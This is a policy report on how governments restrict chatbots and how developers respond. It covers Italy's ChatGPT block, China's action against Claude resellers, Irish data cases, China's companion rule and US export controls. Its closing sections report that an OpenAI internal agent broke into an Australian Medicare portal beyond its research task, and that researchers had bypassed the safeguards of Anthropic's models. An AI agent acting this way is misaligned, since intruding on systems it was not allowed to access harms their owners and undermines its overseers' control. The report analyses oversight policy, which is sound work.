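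On 3 April, the first Monday of the block, VPN searches in Italy were 52 points above the estimate. They averaged about 21 points above it over the working week, and the effect faded within days. The points measure how popular a search is within a country, not the percentage of people who made it. Ordinary use of Tor hardly changed, but use of its unlisted servers, which are harder to detect, rose by about 9%.

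This is good evidence that people wanted to evade the block, but it does not show how many succeeded. Some people who searched for a VPN may never have installed one, and Kreitmeir and Raschky could not obtain daily data on VPN use. They think searches fell because people had found a solution, but some may have given up.

*Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) estimates how much scientists use ChatGPT in countries where OpenAI does not offer it, such as China and Russia. Researchers trained a program to recognise words that early versions of ChatGPT overused, such as "delve", and applied it to scientific papers not yet published in journals. By August 2023, about 12.6% of the papers showed signs of ChatGPT, and use was 7.7% higher in the restricted countries than elsewhere.

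Scientists who do not normally write in English have more reason to use ChatGPT, which could explain the difference. The researchers therefore also compared Asian countries where English is not an official language, and again found more use in those with restrictions. But the method detects only wording, so a co-author or editor abroad may have used ChatGPT to polish some of the papers. Scientists are also probably better than most people at getting around restrictions, and they had months to do so, whereas the Italian block lasted four weeks.

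We can learn little about DeepSeek or Grok from these results. DeepSeek's website stayed open in Italy and South Korea, so people there did not need a VPN, and a rise in VPN searches would not be a useful measure. A better measure would be the number of people who used the app and website before and after each order. For Grok in Southeast Asia, that number should also include people who switched from its website to the version inside X.

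### Effects on software developers

Kreitmeir and Raschky also studied whether the block affected people's work. They looked at over 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared those in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain. The comparison covered four working days before the block and four after it began.

Italian users' output showed no significant overall change in quantity or quality, except that they became about a third less likely to close an "issue" (a reported bug or a request for a change) on a given day. Only about 1.4% of users in the sample closed one on an average day.

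Less experienced users, defined in the study as those who joined GitHub in 2017 or later, did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days without it, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code they could not easily recognise, but acknowledge that it may instead have distracted them. The result for accepted changes is stronger than the one for output, since most of the output results weaken once the calculation allows for the number of outcomes tested.

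The study's main weakness is that it covers only the first week of the block, just before Easter, when people may still have been adjusting. The data also do not show who had been using ChatGPT. A further limitation is that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that used OpenAI's technology, remained available.

The 2024 paper replaced a 2023 version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky), which reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% for two working days. That figure counted only releases, which are versions of a program ready for others to use, by developers who listed an employer or other organisation. About 2.4% of these developers made a release on a typical day. Broader measures of output showed no significant change.

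*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period and finds a loss. It compares GitHub users in Italy with similar users in France and Portugal, 88,022 in all, from eight weeks before the four-week block to four weeks after it. During the block, Italian users' productivity, measured as the total number of new projects, code changes and proposed changes, fell by 6.4%. Italians averaged about six of these a week, so the average user lost roughly one and a half over the whole block.

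The newest quarter of users accounted for most of the effect. Their productivity fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned, while more experienced users showed no significant change. Italians also started using 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the block, though the statistical evidence for this drop is weaker.

The two studies disagree about whether beginners gained or lost. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to capture the effects on software development. That cannot be the whole explanation, because their estimates show the largest fall, about 8%, in the first week, when Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall change. The studies also chose different comparison countries and defined beginners differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether someone did anything on a given day, whereas Bonabi and colleagues counted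 how much they did. If a programmer worked more slowly but still contributed every day, the slowdown would appear only in Bonabi and colleagues' data.

The longer study probably gives a better estimate of the loss from the whole block. Still, the average loss was small, and neither study can show whether beginners who rely on ChatGPT learn less in the long run.

### Share prices and financial analysts

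In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) matched 228 listed Italian firms with 228 firms of similar size, industry and profitability elsewhere in the EU and in Britain. They then compared industries such as information and professional services, where ChatGPT could do many of the workers' tasks, with less exposed industries.

Between 31 March and 28 April 2023, exposed Italian firms' shares did about 9% worse than the comparison predicted. Shares in small firms and in young firms each did about 7% worse. The paper's explanation is that ChatGPT had given these firms cheap access to skills that larger competitors already had. The Italian stock market as a whole showed no significant effect.

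Roughly half of the 9% gap reflects gains abroad, so it does not mean that exposed Italian firms lost 9% of their value. Over the same weeks, exposed firms elsewhere in Europe did 4.7% better than less exposed ones. The estimate also gives large companies more weight, so a few of them could strongly influence the result.

The exposed firms' shares did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the block had damaged investors' confidence in these firms' long-term prospects. But the shares might also have stayed down because something other than the block had lowered their prices. The researchers tried to rule out one alternative, that exposed firms react more strongly to any bad news about Italy. They found no similar fall after the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italian government debt in August 2022.

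The working paper also compared financial analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who covered the same Italian companies. Both groups forecast the same profits, but only the analysts in Italy had lost normal access to ChatGPT. They became 10.9% less likely to issue a forecast in a given month. The sample was fairly small, with 177 analysts, about a third of them in Italy.

*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the published version, concentrates on this part of the research. Its abstract leaves out the share-price result, so the 9% figure still depends on the working paper. The researchers used software that detects AI-generated text and found that analysts in Italy used AI less during the block. The analysts' forecasts also became less accurate. The gap between the buying and selling prices of Italian shares widened, which usually means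 investors are less sure what a share is worth.

Such software makes mistakes, but this is the most direct evidence that the block reduced use of ChatGPT. It is also consistent with the evidence that some people evaded the block, because many organisations, as Kreitmeir and Raschky note, forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks. A freelance programmer could therefore get round the block at home while an analyst at a bank obeyed it.

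### China's action against resellers

Chinese authorities have targeted businesses that help people evade restrictions. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and the Chinese government also restricts foreign chatbots. Resellers pass customers' questions to American models and return the answers for a fee, according to 方 (2026), in *中國AI黑市繞道串接美頂級模型 四成交易用加密幣洗錢付款*.

In June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security warned software developers about these "relay" services, citing privacy breaches and illegal data trading (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). In July, Anthropic strengthened its detection after reports that Chinese companies, including Ant Group and ByteDance, had accessed Claude through overseas entities and cloud services (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*).

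By early August, several relay services had stopped or reduced access to GPT and Claude, according to 大纪元's *中共封杀海外AI中转站 运营者称遭警察传唤* (2026). One operator said in a group chat that police in Hangzhou had summoned and punished him, and had set a deadline for removing unlicensed platforms. This police action is much less well documented than the ministry's warning. The evidence is a screenshot that circulated online, and 大纪元, the Chinese edition of The Epoch Times, strongly opposes the Chinese government.

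Resellers are a sensible target for a government because they are far fewer than users and have to advertise to find customers. But the trade continued, and in October IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) summarised a report that it had grown rapidly. One occupant of a Beijing office building said that six of its roughly 30 tenants were selling access to Claude, according to The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.

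The size of the market is uncertain. Markovic's (2026) *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* reports over 10,800 servers in its summary, far below the 80,000 in its headline. Neither figure shows how the market changed over the summer, so the authorities may have reduced the trade or merely moved it to other sellers.

Payment controls have limits too, because some proxy services accept cryptocurrency. 方 reports that Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing such payments, found that 40 of the 100 services it examined in *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) accepted cryptocurrency. The other 60 presumably depend on ordinary payment methods, which the authorities can disrupt more easily.

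### Who bears the cost?

The Italian studies suggest that a ban mainly affects people who follow their employer's rules, have little experience or work for small firms. People determined to keep using the chatbot lose some time and may have to pay for a VPN. This is unfair, but how much the evasion matters depends on the reason for the ban. A programmer who evaded the Italian block to check some code did little harm to anyone else, whereas a block on Grok is meant to stop people who would evade it to undress a classmate in a photograph.

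Evasion can also create new risks. Customers of a Chinese reseller send their questions to the American developer through an unknown business that may keep or sell them. A restriction meant to protect privacy may therefore leave some users with less of it. Users who appear to be abroad may also miss protections that a developer added for their country, such as the age checks OpenAI introduced in Italy.

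The harm a ban does also depends on which other chatbots are available. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible during the Italian block, but Bonabi and colleagues say neither had launched in Europe. Bertomeu and colleagues date Bard's European launch to July 2023, so Bonabi and colleagues seem to be right, at least about Bard. Italians who lost ChatGPT in 2023 had few good substitutes. Someone who loses one chatbot in 2026 can usually switch to another within minutes, so a similar block would probably disrupt their work less.

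Chatbots are harder to replace when users are emotionally attached to them. *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a new Chinese rule forced ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to withdraw their AI-companion apps in July 2026, and that users grieved for their lost companions. A VPN doesn't help when the company has closed the service. The studies of Italy measured code, share prices and forecasts, so they would not have captured this kind of loss.

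### Can a leaky ban still put pressure on a developer?

A developer can lose a good deal of business to a ban even if many individuals evade it. Companies are valuable customers, and they are unlikely to sign a contract for a service that their staff can reach only through a VPN. The developer also loses people who have never tried the chatbot and have little reason to get around the ban. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy only four months after launching it, so it was giving up future customers as well as existing ones.

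Evasion weakens the pressure on the developer, because a subscriber who uses a VPN may keep paying and the developer keeps a user who might otherwise have moved to a competitor. But evidence from Italian analysts suggests that some professional users stopped using the chatbot, and a developer that hopes to sell to their employers has to take that into account.

This argument holds only if the developer wants legal business in the country. DeepSeek said it had no plans to enter the Italian market, and its chatbot was free, so the Garante's order threatened little income. In China, by contrast, Anthropic itself is refusing customers. Resellers may even bring it some revenue, but they defeat the restriction's purpose of controlling who can use Claude.

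## Do bans and referrals change how developers behave?

Developers have often changed something after a government acted against their chatbot, usually a notice, a user setting or a filter, and usually only in the country or region concerned. Some have also changed what data they train on, but there is no known case of a developer retraining a released model because of a ban or referral.

### What counts as a change

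A developer that receives an order or complaint can change:

- its legal notices, as DeepSeek did when it published a privacy policy in Korean;
- the controls it gives users, such as a form for objecting to the use of their data;
- the filters that refuse some requests or hold back some answers, even though the model could still produce them;
- the model itself, or the data and methods used to train it;
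- the way it releases products, for example by testing a function before launch or postponing it.

Changes further down the list usually cost more and are harder for outsiders to check, but they aren't always more useful to the public. A filter that reliably stopped Grok from undressing people in photographs would help a woman pictured in one more than removing her old posts from its training data.

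Where a change applies and how long it lasts also matter. Most of the cases are less than two years old, so calling a change "lasting" can often mean only that nobody has reported a reversal.

### Ireland's case over Grok's training data

X began using European users' public posts to train Grok on 7 May 2024. Users could not opt out until 16 July, and at first only some of them had the option, according to Verdict. The Irish Data Protection Commission asked X to stop using the posts or to postpone the next version of Grok, but X refused, The Journal (2024) reported from the court.

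The commission then used section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act for the first time. The section lets it ask the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit the use of personal data when people's rights need urgent protection. The commission asked for an order covering any AI system that X trained, and X called the request "draconian". X also argued that it had used less than 0.001% of its European users' public posts, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm.

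At the hearing on 8 August, X agreed to suspend its use of the posts. The judge, Leonie Reynolds, accepted that the matter was urgent because X seemed to agree that extra safeguards were necessary, but had introduced them months after it started using the posts. On 4 September, X made its promise permanent and the court closed the case, according to the Data Protection Commission (2024).

The Journal reported that X promised to delete the posts it had gathered for Grok between 7 May and 1 August 2024, and not to use them. These terms did not prevent X from training on later posts or require it to retrain or delete any model already trained on the old ones. Euronews (2024) described the promise much more broadly, as a permanent end to the collection of EU users' data for AI training.

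Even so, this is some of the best evidence that legal pressure works. X had refused the commission's requests but gave way at the first hearing, without being fined or banned.

The case does not seem to have changed X's general approach. In April 2025 the commission opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train Grok (Data Protection Commission (2025)). In February 2026 it opened another, into the sexualised images (Data Protection Commission (2026)). Neither inquiry had a known outcome as of December 2026. In November 2026 X suspended training on information its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people, again at the commission's request, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026).

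The commission got more from Meta than from X, partly because it acted earlier. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause a plan to train AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts in the EU, whereas X had already been using people's posts for three months by the time it was in court. Meta went ahead in May 2025 with clearer notices, better ways to object, steps to remove identifying details from the data, and filters on what the models produce, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. The commission does not deserve all the credit, because the campaign group noyb had complained about the plan in several countries, as Digital Journal reported.

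The commission also advises companies privately before they launch products in the EU. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this as a voluntary arrangement that lets the regulator influence a product's design. The advice may well lead to changes that the public never hears about, but outsiders can't easily check this, and the regulator is describing its own work.

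### China's rule on companion chatbots

Ireland acted against one company at a time, while China issued a general rule on chatbots that imitate a human personality and offer ongoing emotional interaction. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies published the rule on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July.

The rule does not ban AI companions for adults. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out its main requirements:

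- Companies must not offer minors virtual partners or relatives.
- They must identify minors and give them a restricted version with time limits.
- They must not encourage emotional dependence in users of any age, and must remind people how long they have been chatting after every two hours of continuous use.
- They must assess a service's safety and report to the authorities before launching it, and again when it reaches one million registered or 100,000 monthly users.
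- App stores must check that a company has done this before they list its app.

Customer service, work assistants, education and research are exempt if they do not involve continuing emotional interaction.

Tencent removed user-made characters from its assistant Yuanbao on 30 June. ByteDance and Alibaba did the same with Doubao and Qwen on 15 July, ten days after telling users about the change. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen about 166 million, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026). All three companies kept the assistants running.

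ByteDance kept its separate companion app, Maoxiang. It gave Doubao users three months to move their characters there before deleting them on 15 October, while Alibaba shut its feature at once (Sixth Tone, *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, 2026). Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, doubts that the rule will do much to hold back AI companions, because companies are already working on alternatives (Fu, *‘I still miss him’*, 2026).

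The rule probably caused the withdrawals. Three competitors removed the same feature within about two weeks, just before or on the day the rule took effect. Shanghai's internet authority had also applied pressure. Maynard (2026), in *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots*, notes that it removed more than 14,000 user-made companion bots in a campaign against AI misuse. But a campaign in one city would not explain why all three withdrawals came so close to the date the rule took effect.

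A general rule has several advantages over action against one company. The authorities did not have to prove that ByteDance had harmed anyone, and Alibaba could not win over Doubao's users by keeping the same feature. The companies also had three months to prepare. By comparison, the Garante's order against OpenAI took effect immediately and did not apply to competing chatbots.

But the Chinese rule is vague, and the companies seem to have gone further than it required. They removed the characters for everyone, when they could have kept them for adults with age checks and reminders. An order to one company can be more precise. Italy's competition authority, for example, agreed with DeepSeek on where its warnings would appear and what information they would contain.

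Enforcement was also uneven, because smaller companion apps kept running. Just Security found that Maoxiang's privacy policy provided only that the app "may" check a user's age. A 15-year-old who lost a virtual boyfriend on Doubao could perhaps have found another on a less careful app.

General rules alone do not explain all of this, because ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are Chinese companies and their government has many other ways to pressure them. The EU's new ban on nudification tools will be a better test of whether foreign developers respond in the same way, but it has only just begun to apply.

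### What changed in each case

| Case | What the authority wanted | What changed | How soon | Where | Did it last? | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | An end to unlawful data use, then nine conditions | Notices, objection forms, age checks | Most within four weeks | Forms in much of Europe, age checks in Italy | No known reversal | Investigations elsewhere; work OpenAI had already begun |
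| Grok's training, Ireland, 2024 | No training on Europeans' posts | X deleted twelve weeks of posts | Suspended at the first hearing | EU and EEA users' posts | Yes, for those posts | Few, since X had refused earlier requests |
| Meta's training, Ireland, 2024 | A pause | Delay, then notices, controls, cleaner data and filters | Before the training went ahead | EU and EEA | The pause lasted nearly a year | noyb's complaints |
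| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 (data protection) | An end to processing Italians' data | Nothing known after the order | | | | |
| DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | Better privacy practices | Korean policy, age check, no more prompts sent to Volcano | About three months | Policy and age check in Korea, the rest unclear | No known reversal | Restrictions in other countries |
| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 (consumer law) | Clear warnings about false answers | Warnings in Italian, and a promise to reduce errors | About a year | Warnings in Italy | No known breach | Few |
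| Grok's images, Southeast Asia, 2026 | Effective safeguards | A filter on undressing real people | Four days after the first block | Worldwide, but only on X | Partly | Press coverage; Ofcom, India and California |
| Grok's images, Netherlands, 2026 | No undressing of Dutch residents | Nothing documented | | | | |
| Companion characters, China, 2026 | Safety checks and no encouragement of dependence | Three assistants dropped user-made characters | By the day the rule took effect | China | No known reversal | Shanghai's campaign |

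The quick changes were mostly small. A company can translate a privacy policy or delete a set of posts in days without making its chatbot worse. Reducing false answers, as DeepSeek promised to do in Italy, would matter far more to users.

How quickly a company complied also depended on what it stood to lose. X faced a court order that it said would interfere with running its platform in Europe, whereas DeepSeek had little to lose by ignoring the Garante. But DeepSeek cooperated in South Korea, so a developer's willingness to comply can vary between markets.

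The table can't show how much each pressure contributed. The Irish and Chinese cases are the clearest, the first because X had already refused to stop and the second because three Chinese companies acted together. Grok's image filter is the hardest to explain because so many pressures came at once. Advertisers and app stores may also have pressured X, but there is little public evidence of how much this mattered.

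### Does losing a market deter more than a fine?

The usual argument for blocking a chatbot is that a large company can ignore a fine that may never come, but will notice at once if it loses customers. Whether this is right depends on the numbers, as a simple example shows. All the figures in it are invented except the DSA's 6% ceiling on fines.

A hypothetical company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion a year faces a maximum DSA fine of €600 million. If it has a 10% chance of paying that maximum, its expected cost is 0.10 × €600 million = €60 million. If it would pay only after three years and applies a 10% annual discount rate, the expected cost today falls to €60 million ÷ 1.1³, or about €45 million.

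Now suppose a country that supplies 2% of the company's turnover blocks the chatbot. A year-long block would cost the company €200 million in sales. A four-week block like Italy's would cost it about €15 million, a quarter of the expected fine.

| Assumptions | Expected fine | Length of block that costs the same |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of the maximum fine; country supplies 2% of turnover | €60 million | 3.6 months |
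| The same, but the company pays after three years | €45 million | 2.7 months |
| 50% chance of the maximum fine | €300 million | 18 months |
| 10% chance of a fine one-tenth of the maximum | €6 million | 11 days |
| 10% chance of the maximum fine; country supplies 20% of turnover | €60 million | 11 days |

A short block in a small country is a weaker threat than a one-in-ten chance of the maximum fine. A block is the stronger threat if it lasts for months, the market is large, or the company expects little or no fine.

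Lost sales are only a rough measure of the damage from a block. The company saves the cost of serving those customers, and some may keep paying through a VPN, but customers who move to a competitor may never return. A company deciding whether to take a risk should also multiply the loss by the probability that a government will impose a block.

The chance that a company will pay a fine is the hardest figure to estimate. Companies have paid barely €20 million of the roughly €4.5 billion in data protection fines that Ireland has imposed, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). They may still pay much more, because a court must confirm each fine first. These fines also fall under the GDPR rather than the DSA.

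Fines can come years after the first complaints. In September 2026 the commission fined Google more than €400 million over complaints that went back as far as 2018, and Google had already changed several of its practices before the fine (The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026)). Courts can also annul a fine even when they agree that the company broke the law. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled Amazon's €746 million fine because the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality (Cross-Border Data Forum).

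Blocks and fines also influence different decisions. A block costs the company money every day until the government is satisfied, so it gives the company a reason to fix the problem quickly. A fine for past conduct is still due after the company has fixed everything. It should therefore matter most before a launch, when the company decides how much testing to do, but only if managers believe the company will have to pay.

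The Chinese case suggests that access to a market can matter far more to companies than fines. The highest fine under the companion rule is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, which is negligible for ByteDance. But the authorities can also order a company to stop the service, and app stores can remove its app. If the companies were responding to the penalties at all, they were surely worried about losing the service or the app listing.

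### Does one country's demand change the chatbot everywhere?

Companies sometimes apply a large market's rules worldwide because this is simpler than running several versions of a product. When the large market is the EU, scholars call this the "Brussels effect". If chatbot developers commonly did this, one strict regulator could protect people in many countries.

These cases offer little evidence that national action changes how developers treat users worldwide. OpenAI offered its objection form only in countries with the GDPR or similar laws, and its stronger age checks only in Italy. China's rule covers services offered to the public in China, and Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* notes that the draft did not cover products aimed at users abroad.

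X's promise to the Irish court was also limited to users in the EU and EEA. Switzerland belongs to neither, and its data protection commissioner closed a preliminary investigation in March 2025 because users could object to X's use of their public posts for training (FDPIC's *Conclusion of preliminary investigation X formerly Twitter* (2025)). Swiss users therefore had to opt out through a setting, while X deleted EU and EEA users' posts from its training data.

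The best example of a worldwide change is X's January 2026 rule against undressing real people in photographs, but it can't be attributed to any single market. X also geoblocked a related function, so it was willing to run different versions in different countries when it could.

Regulators have mostly obtained changes that a company can easily confine to one country, such as an Italian notice for Italians or an age check for people with an Italian internet address. Training a separate model for every country is harder, so if a regulator persuades a developer to train its main model differently, users everywhere will probably get the result. DeepSeek's promise to reduce false answers is an example of this second kind of change.

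### Geoblocking, delay and the choice of Ireland

Companies can also respond by leaving, as OpenAI did in Italy while it made changes. DeepSeek withdrew its app there but not its website, so it gave up little and had less reason to improve.

Delay can lead a developer to improve its plans, as it did when Meta postponed its AI training in Europe for almost a year. But X refused when Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked it to postpone the next version of Grok. A company racing its competitors may prefer a dispute with a regulator to losing several months, particularly if it expects any penalty to come years later.

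A company can also choose its regulator by opening its main EU office in a particular country. OpenAI defeated the Italian fine with an argument based on its Irish company. X, Google and Meta also answer mainly to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. They may not have chosen Ireland for lenient enforcement, since Google and Meta were there long before the GDPR and the country's low corporate tax is an obvious attraction.

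The commission has not been consistently lenient, either. It took X to court, and the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records a €530 million fine on TikTok for sending European users' data to China. These decisions might have disappointed a company that expected lenient regulation in Dublin, but the state has collected little money in fines.

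## How much can these tools contribute to the oversight of frontier models?

Governments have mostly used their powers over chatbots to address problems that users could see, such as a missing age check or an indecent image. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can also cause harm that no user sees. A developer may find in its own tests that a new model can break into computers, or the model may actually break into some before the public has heard of it.

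To deal with such models, authorities need:

- information before release, because afterwards a dangerous ability is already in users' hands;
- technical testing, because a developer's own account of its model may be incomplete or too optimistic;
- the power to stop or delay a release, or to withdraw a model;
- reach over use inside the developer, where a model may run without the safeguards that the public version has;
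- coordination between states, because a model trained in one country can affect people in all the others.

| Tool | Information before release | Technical testing | Power to stop or delay | Use inside the developer | Coordination between states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National block | No | Only informal checks before lifting it | In one country, after release | No | No |
| Government-device ban | Only what a supplier tells a buyer | Only if the buyer chooses to test | Official use only | No | No |
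| Processing limitation | On personal data only | Rarely | Where personal data are involved | Training on personal data | Through the one-stop-shop in the EU |
| Court order | Only what comes out in the case | By the parties | Yes, if the law supports it | Possible but untried | No |
| DSA | On new functions of designated services | Yearly outside audits | Slowly, and suspension only as a last resort | No | Across the EU |
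| US export controls | No | No | Worldwide and immediately | Foreign employees only | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | In the EU | Disputed | Across the EU |

Most of the older tools let an authority block access to a model but give it little information about the model itself. The Philippines, for example, checked Grok's safeguards only after blocking it. Data protection law can also restrict how a model is trained, and Ireland used it to stop X from training Grok on some people's posts. But it is of little use against a model that learned to hack from public computer code. Courts are more flexible, though consumer law is an awkward basis for Florida's request to halt OpenAI's new models.

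### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it shut off both models for all its customers. It explained the decision the same day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

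The letter relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it tell a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that certain countries' military intelligence services will obtain a product. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that Lutnick said he feared Chinese and Russian military intelligence would exploit the models.

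Both provisions already existed, but the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. It had also told companies in three advisory opinions, the last in 2014, that using software remotely did not count as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought it had no such power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority, but no ruling is known.

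According to press reports that Mayer Brown cites, the trigger was a warning from an American company. It told senior officials that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards, which could let people use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the method essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said this had exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

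Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. But outsiders could hardly judge who was right, because the letter gave no details and the government had described its evidence to the company only verbally. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

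The controls ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted some "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that the department had reviewed its security concerns and Anthropic had worked with the government in the meantime.

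No other measure against a chatbot has stopped a model worldwide as quickly as the US action against Fable 5, but it came after Anthropic had already released the model to a vast number of people. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had all helped Anthropic to test the model's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. The US therefore had early access and a chance to raise concerns, but it acted only when a private company complained.

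The controls also depended on a user's nationality, which was an odd criterion. An American criminal could legally have used Fable 5, while a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could not have worked on its safeguards.

### What can only the home state do?

The United States could shut off the models everywhere because Anthropic and its managers are there. A country where a company has only users can block its residents' access, fine the company or threaten its sales, but it can't stop the company from training a model, using it in its home country or selling it elsewhere.

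It also has no say when the home state acts. A decision in Washington cut off Europeans' access to both models, and the European Commission was left to assess the effects. Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, responded that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk, according to China Daily (2026).

A home state may not need an order to influence how a developer releases its models. Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, the White House set up a voluntary scheme for developers to work with the government on releasing frontier models. On 26 June another American developer announced that it had shown the government its next models and was releasing them first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Such a request is hard to refuse two weeks after the same government effectively shut down a competitor's best products.

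Other states have had to rely on developers' goodwill. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Anthropic had earlier turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. By contrast, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Britain did better than the EU, since its institute tested Fable 5 before launch. A state without a leading developer can evidently get early access if it has testers whom developers want to work with, but developers can still refuse.

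### The breach of an Australian health portal

A week after the letter to Anthropic, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI had assigned it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

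In the early morning of 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried to obtain non-public data from a national health institute and failed. It then found a way to make the server of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, follow its instructions without a password. It took both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information.

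| Date (2026) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after reviewing billions of past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |
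| 19 September | The prime minister's office and other central bodies have been informed | 92 |

Blocking ChatGPT would not have prevented any of this. A national block stops people in Australia from reaching a chatbot on a server abroad, but here OpenAI's agent connected to an Australian website that was open to the internet. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was also internal, so no Australian could have used it or noticed that it was behaving badly. The government did not learn of the breach until almost three months later.

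A block in September would have taken ChatGPT away from millions of people over something ChatGPT had not done, though it might have pushed OpenAI to report incidents sooner. Repairing the portal was more urgent. The other tools fit no better, because a ban on government devices covers only what officials use, a data protection order applies only where personal data is involved, and a platform law applies only to platforms.

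A duty to report could have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, but not the 54 days before that, when OpenAI had not yet noticed anything to report. To shorten that earlier period, OpenAI would have had to watch its agents more closely while they were running. The government was also at fault for a delay of almost 36 hours, because OpenAI had written to an address for tips from the public and nobody there read the email in that time.

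Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee and described new internal measures against rogue agents, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

#### Australia's proposals

On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a safety regulator for AI and binding standards for frontier companies. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), the standards would require companies to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep security controls in place during development and after release, and report incidents quickly. McGuirk's *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) lists "misaligned behavior", meaning conduct that conflicts with what the developer intended, among the reportable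 incidents.

The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach. One is to consider a new crime of "failure to prevent" harm. A company would be guilty if a model it developed did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. It is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law, and Albanese avoided the question when a journalist asked. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, argued that companies should not be able to escape by saying they "didn't know the computer was loaded" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

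These proposals fit the failure much better than a block would, because they cover development and do not depend on what a chatbot tells its users. But the standards would apply to companies that want to operate in Australia, and an agent can break into an Australian website even if its developer sells nothing there. The "failure to prevent" crime might cover that case, if Australia could bring a foreign company to court. The government has not said how large the penalties would be, and it does not expect to introduce the legislation until 2027.

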